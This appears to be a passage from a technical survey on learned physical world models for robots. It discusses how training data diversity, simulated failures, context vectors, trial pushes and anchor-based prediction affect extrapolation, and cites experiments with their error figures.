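Assuming constant velocity works for a ball speeding up on a slope because the robot only looks ahead by about 0.16 seconds. On a 10-degree slope a solid ball accelerates at about 1.2 metres per second squared, so ignoring the acceleration misplaces the ball by about 1.5 centimetres, which a gripper can tolerate. For the same reason, the robot can have a high success rate even when its physics is slightly wrong. All three versions also pass the velocity to a learned network, so the experiment compares ways of feeding that network, not a formula with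 a network.

The accuracy of a hand-written rule is limited by the measurements that go into it. In Xiao and Ghaffari's clips, a constant-acceleration rule fitted to six noisy positions had an error of 0.744, worse than the 0.616 from assuming the object stays where it is. A constant-velocity rule had an error of 0.449, and LaWM had 0.368.

The rule also stops working when the object collides with something. Syed and colleagues dropped a ball through a grid of pegs and gave the robot up to 1.6 seconds to catch it. AHEAD, which stops predicting when its sampled futures disagree, succeeded 48.6 per cent of the time. With a fixed five-step prediction, success fell to 31.4 per cent. Syed and colleagues suggest learned models of motion after a collision as a natural extension.

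## Choosing training data that reveals the law

Conservation laws narrow the possible outcomes of a collision, but a model still has to learn from its training data how hard one object pushes another. In Kang and colleagues' simulator, size always determines mass, so no architecture can learn from the clips which of the two matters. Adding some large, light balls would show which one does.

In the earlier example, a model that inferred mass from size got the first ball's velocity wrong by 2.4, a squared error of 5.76. If one training collision in a hundred involved such a ball, the size rule would add about 0.058 to the average loss and the mass rule would add nothing. Training would favour the mass rule, provided the model could observe mass.

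The training data have to vary the cause of the motion independently of the cues a model could use in its place, and the model's input has to contain something that depends on the cause.

### What each kind of extra data adds

"More data" can mean several things, and they help with different shifts.

| Added data | Example | Shift it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| More samples | More clips at speeds 1 to 4 | None; it improves accuracy in familiar conditions | Everything outside the range |
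| Wider ranges | Speeds up to 8 | Extrapolation, which becomes interpolation | Speeds above 8 |
| More combinations | Large and small balls, each both slow and fast | New combinations | Sizes and speeds outside the ranges |
| Interventions | The same scene run twice, with one push changed | Situations in which a misleading cue no longer holds | Causes that nobody varied |
| Several environments | The same scenes under different gravity | Changed physical constants | Constants that the model can't observe |

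More samples usually bring diminishing returns. *A Pretrained Model for Bayesian Filtering in Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a network that estimates the state of systems it was not trained on. Raising the number of trajectories from 20,471 to 301,873, while keeping the same 20,471 training systems, cut the average error on unseen systems by only 7.16 per cent.

In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied how it was divided, from about 20,000 systems with one starting point each to about 156 systems with 128 starting points each. Models trained on more systems had lower error on unseen ones. The systems were chaotic equations, not moving objects, and were generated by altering and combining 129 known equations. The researchers reserved 20 of the known equations, and everything derived from them, for testing. This is good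 evidence for varying the law itself, but it doesn't show how to prepare a model for higher speeds under one law.

Widening the ranges in the training data prepares a model for higher speeds but requires more cases. Doubling the range of one factor at the same spacing takes twice as many cases, and doubling the ranges of six factors takes 64 times as many.

### Simulated failures

Recordings of robots mostly show tasks going well, so a model trained on them rarely sees an object slip or tip over. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five pretrained video models that predict a scene from one image and the robot's movements. About half of the simulated test clips involved failures. The best model's error in object motion was only 10.4 per cent lower than a baseline's that assumed nothing moved, and two models did worse than the baseline.

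The researchers then took successful simulated grasps and changed the gripper's position, its angle or the moment it closed. This gave about 62,000 recordings of 96 objects being lifted, pushed, tilted or dropped. They continued training three of the models on 25,600 segments, nearly half of them from failed attempts.

Extra training data reduced the average error in object position for one model, Cosmos3 Nano, from 9.07 to 6.81 pixels. Adding two training signals, one focused on the area around the object and one on tracking points on its surface, lowered it to 6.51. The data therefore accounted for most of the total 28.2 per cent improvement. On objects absent from the extra training, the error fell by 35.0 per cent to 6.41 pixels, about the same as on the objects it had included. The pretrained model had apparently lacked examples of this kind of motion more than examples of these objects.

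Zhao and colleagues also tested 100 pairs of runs that began with the same image and continued with different actions, comparing the predicted difference between the two futures with the true one. The pretrained model's error was 7.35 (in thousandths), worse than the 6.06 from assuming nothing moves. After the extra training, it was 4.17. A model can't do well on this test by learning what usually happens to a marker, because the marker slips in one run and rises in the other.

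With training sets of equal size, replacing half of the successful holds with failed contacts by a closed gripper cut the error on such contacts from 12.78 to 10.48 pixels. The error on successful holds rose slightly, from 7.09 to 7.33 pixels. A model learns from failures how a loose object responds, but it still needs examples of a firm grip to predict that a held object stays put.

The method didn't work for every model. DreamDojo's error in object motion rose from 9.57 to 11.81 pixels after the same kind of training, although its predictions of the gripper improved. For real videos, the researchers measured how closely the predicted images resembled the true ones and the share of videos with no evident visual faults, but not the error in object motion. The resemblance improved modestly for Cosmos3 Nano, which is only weak evidence about how well it predicts the motion of real objects.

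### Varied throwers and places

Simulators make it easy to vary one thing at a time. In *FIDO the Robot Dog*, Pan, Du and colleagues (2026) sought real-world variety by having a four-legged robot play fetch with passers-by. The robot recorded 75 throws by 18 people in three outdoor places in 59 minutes. The researchers fine-tuned a small vision-language model to predict a ball's later positions in the image from five earlier positions and one frame, then tested it on badminton shuttlecocks and baseball pitches without further training.

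They also recorded two less varied sets of the same size, with two of the researchers as the throwers. The table gives the typical position error as a fraction of path length.

| Extra training data | Throwers | Places | Badminton | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Internet videos of thrown objects | – | – | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Fetch | 2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Fetch | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
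| Fetch | 18 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Fetch, positions only, no image | 18 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.30 |

More varied throws helped in both sports. Training on throws by two people in one place made the model worse than no extra training, and for baseball this was still true when they threw in three places. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model had picked up the two throwers' habits. Going from two throwers to 18 helped more than going from one place to three, but other differences may have affected the comparison, since the large group threw on different occasions and the two original throwers, both researchers, may have thrown unusually alike.

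Giving the model the image as well as the positions did not change its error in baseball. It helped a lot in badminton, perhaps because an image can show that the object is a shuttlecock, which slows down far more quickly than a ball.

An error of 0.30 of the path length is still large, about 150 pixels over a path of 500. The model had learned something useful about thrown objects in general, but it was a long way from the law of projectile motion. In a further test, a robot that used the model to catch a slowly falling balloon succeeded 12 times out of 50, the same as with no extra training. Training on five recorded balloon throws alone also gave 12 catches, and training on both kinds of data gave 17.

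### Inferring constants from a short observation

Varying gravity during training helps only if the model can infer the strength of gravity from its input. Suppose a model receives only the current position and velocity, and half its training clips come from the Earth, where gravity is 9.8 metres per second squared, and half from the Moon, where it is 1.6. Its squared error is lowest when it predicts the average acceleration, 5.7, which is wrong in both places.

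Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model*, gave each environment its own small adjustment to a shared network. The parameters for environment e are

θ_e = θ_c + W ξ_e

where θ_c is a set of parameters common to all environments, W is a shared matrix, and ξ_e is a *context vector* of at most two numbers. Training fits all three together and penalises large adjustments. In a new environment, the method freezes θ_c and W and fits only ξ_e, for which one recorded trajectory can be enough.

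A theorem in the paper explains why a context vector of two numbers can be enough. If the governing equation depends linearly on a few varying constants, the directions in which training on different environments would move the shared parameters span no more dimensions than there are constants. A ball falling with drag obeys dv/dt = −g − cv, which is linear in g and c, so two dimensions are enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model extrapolates. Gravity on Mars, 3.7 m/s², lies between the Moon's and the Earth's, but Jupiter's, about 25 m/s², would need a context vector well outside the training values, where the network's output may not keep changing in proportion.

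Many later methods read the constants from an observation in a single pass instead of fitting them. What the observation must contain depends on the constant. In the simulated pushing task of *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, a gliding object's speed decays as

|v(t)| = |v(0)| e^(−γt)

where γ is the drag coefficient. If the speed halves in one second, γ is 0.69, whatever the object's mass. The mass shows only when something pushes the object and changes its velocity, so a clip of pure gliding can't reveal it.

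A network may also ignore constants it could infer, because the latest movements are often enough to predict the next one. *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (Dai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counters this by pairing separate trajectories of the same system. For two balls joined by a spring, the paired trajectories have different starting states and pushes but the same mass, drag and stiffness. One training term makes the contexts computed from the two trajectories agree, while keeping contexts varied overall. Another uses the context from one trajectory to predict the other's future. Recent motion in the first trajectory doesn't help with this prediction, so only what the trajectories share can help.

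For each of 256 new spring systems, the model saw an earlier trajectory and then predicted a new one from a single starting state. Its error was 0.107, compared with 0.138 for the same kind of model without pairing. The researchers also swapped in context from a system with a different mass, drag or stiffness, leaving the rest of the input unchanged. Predictions were best when the context matched the system being predicted, so the model was using the constants and not merely storing them.

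The researchers' choice of which trajectories to pair determined what the context contained. In a version of the pushing task, they first paired trajectories that shared only mass, and a linear probe could recover mass with an R² of 0.527 and drag with an R² of 0.308. When the pairs shared both mass and drag, the R² rose to 0.925 for drag but fell to 0.071 for mass. Choosing pairs that make one constant easier to learn can therefore cause the context to lose another.

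The evidence that pairing helps is weaker outside the training range. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the paired method kept a 4.1 per cent advantage in familiar conditions when the baseline received equal extra training. In unfamiliar conditions, the baseline's error was up to 1.1 per cent lower. Pairing also reduced the error of a variant of Kirchmeyer and colleagues' method, but by less than the typical difference between training runs.

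### Trial pushes and out-of-range constants

A robot can cause revealing events instead of waiting for them. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) has a simulated robot try random actions in a new scene, compresses the recording into a single vector, and uses that vector in every later prediction. Training requires groups of recordings made under the same physics, but no measurements of the physical constants.

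Their hardest task was striking a puck so that it stopped at a target, with mass, friction and air drag all varying. In 15 new settings, after training on 135 others, the robot succeeded in 26.7 per cent of attempts without the clip and 56.0 per cent with it. A model given the true constants reached 66.7 per cent.

In another task, Luo and colleagues set the damping in one joint of a robot arm outside the training range. The model given the true damping as a number lost much of its accuracy, while the model that used the clip lost little. The researchers suggest that the second model had learned patterns in the motion instead of relying on exact numbers. That seems plausible, because a heavily damped arm may move much like an arm from the training data under a weaker push, even though its damping value is new. The test changed one constant in one task, so it isn't clear how widely this holds.

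*IMPULSE* (Jin and Chou, 2026) uses three test pushes on each of a set of identical-looking T-shaped blocks to estimate its friction, its bounciness and how hard it is to turn. The estimates lowered the error of a one-second forecast by 11.6 to 12.8 per cent on 512 new blocks, and by 11.7 to 14.0 per cent on 128 blocks with properties outside the training range. In the second test, only the predictor had to extrapolate, because the estimator used the same type of contact equations as the simulator and searched a range of values that included the out-of-range ones.

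When fed into the network in a simple way, the exact constants improved the forecast by only 6.9 to 7.8 per cent. A better method of converting the block's predicted position into image features roughly tripled that gain. Jin and Chou found that raw measurements of the pushes worked about as well as their estimates.

Constants can also change during a task. *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (2026) describes a model that infers four context numbers from a robot's motion and motor torques as the robot works. The numbers shifted as the load grew from 0.1 to 4.0 kilograms and shifted back as it shrank. When the researchers replaced these numbers with those for a 0.1-kilogram load, the predicted motion drifted upwards, as if the load were lighter, and the error grew to 25.8 centimetres.

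### Predicting the change from a known example

Another approach keeps the same training data but changes the network's inputs. Ousherovitch and Wang trained a network on cannonballs with launch speeds from 30 to 60, and its prediction fell short of the true path at 65. They then trained a second network to predict a new trajectory from a known one, called the *anchor*, and the differences in launch speed and angle. For a speed of 65, it starts from the shot at 60 and applies a change of +5. The training data included both the anchor and the change, but never together, so the network has to combine familiar inputs in a new way instead of extrapolating. Its predicted curve followed the true path, though the paper shows this in a plot without an error figure.

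The network can't just add a fixed correction, because the effect of +5 depends on the anchor. Without air resistance, a ball launched at 45 degrees lands at a distance of v²/g. Going from 55 to 60 adds 59 metres, and going from 60 to 65 adds 64. The new distance is proportional to

(v + Δ)² = v² × 1 + v × 2Δ + 1 × Δ²

which is a sum of three products, each with one factor from the anchor and one from the change. Imagine a table with a row for every anchor speed and a column for every change. Training fills in only the cells where the final speed is at most 60. Because so few products generate the whole table, the filled cells can determine the empty ones. Ousherovitch and Wang's error bound rests on this condition, which mathematicians call *low rank*.

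In their numerical tests, the squared error for quadratic curves with unfamiliar curvature fell from 120,000 to 733. Giving an ordinary network the true curvature only reduced the error to 118,000. For exponential curves, the improvement was much smaller, from 1.25 to 0.80.

The advantage shrinks further out, where the network has to apply several changes in a row, each starting from its own last prediction. After three steps, its error on the quadratic curves was 163,000, compared with 452,000 for an ordinary network. Its advantage had fallen from 160-fold to less than threefold, though Ousherovitch and Wang describe this as degrading gracefully. On exponential curves, its error after four steps was only 16 per cent lower than the ordinary network's.

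The approach also fails when the new situation involves an event that appears in no training example. If a wall stood 400 metres from the cannon, every training shot would land short of it, within 367 metres, but the shot at 65 metres per second, which would otherwise travel 431 metres, would hit it. Neither the anchors nor the changes to the training data include a bounce, so the network would predict that the ball flies through the wall.

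### Does enough coverage make extrapolation unnecessary?

Training data can feasibly cover every condition the model will meet only when few factors vary, in which case choosing the data carefully may be unnecessary. With k factors at 10 levels each, a full grid has 10^k cells. Two colliding balls that vary in size, mass and speed have six factors and a million cells. Five balls on a flat surface, each with a size, a mass, two coordinates and two velocity components, have 30 factors and 10^30 cells.

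A learner needs far fewer cases if it may assume that the law has a simple form. Suppose the outcome is a sum of terms that each depend on only one factor, or on only two. Counting the independent values that the learner has to find gives the smallest possible number of noiseless, well-chosen cases:

| Factors at 10 levels | Any law at all | Sum of two-factor terms | Sum of one-factor terms |
|---|---|---|---|
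| 3 | 1,000 | 271 | 28 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,270 | 55 |
| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 5,455 | 109 |

Taking logarithms makes Newton's law of gravitation fit the last column, since ln F = ln G + ln m₁ + ln m₂ − 2 ln r. For two masses and a distance, 28 cases could then be as informative as 1,000. Nothing leads a network to treat the data this way unless its design or inputs encourage it.

Experiments fall between the extremes. *PhysiCalWorld* varied three constants in its puck task. After training on 135 settings, the model's predicted puck overlapped the true one by 73.8 per cent in new settings, compared with 75.8 per cent when the model was given the constants. A full grid with ten values of each constant would have had 1,000 settings. Kang and colleagues' video model needed many more than the 6 PHYRE combinations in its smallest training set to generalise, although those 6 already included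 every pair of object types. Ousherovitch and Wang trained on six of the nine ways to nest three types of function and tested on the other three. Their method's error was 0.287, compared with 0.389 for an ordinary network and 0.112 for one given the correct components.

So a model doesn't have to see every combination in the grid. Covering the grid removes the need to extrapolate only where someone can fix the limits in advance. A model for a conveyor belt that never exceeds 2 metres per second, for example, can train on the whole range of speeds. Without such limits, the model may meet values outside the grid, and adding examples within the grid doesn't extend its range. Kang and colleagues trained a model on three million clips of single balls, enough to put an average of 30,000 in each cell of a ten-by-ten grid of sizes and speeds. The model still failed on balls faster than those in its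 training data.

The uses of general-purpose models are harder to cover with training data, because people use these models to compare events that haven't happened. *PAN 2* (2026) gives the example of dropping the same egg onto a different surface. Its case studies vary one factor, hold the rest of the starting state fixed, and check whether the outcome changes in the physically expected direction. A model can easily pass this test while getting the size of the change wrong. On level ground without air resistance, a ball thrown twice as fast at the same angle travels four times as far, but a model that predicted only a 10% increase in distance would still pass.
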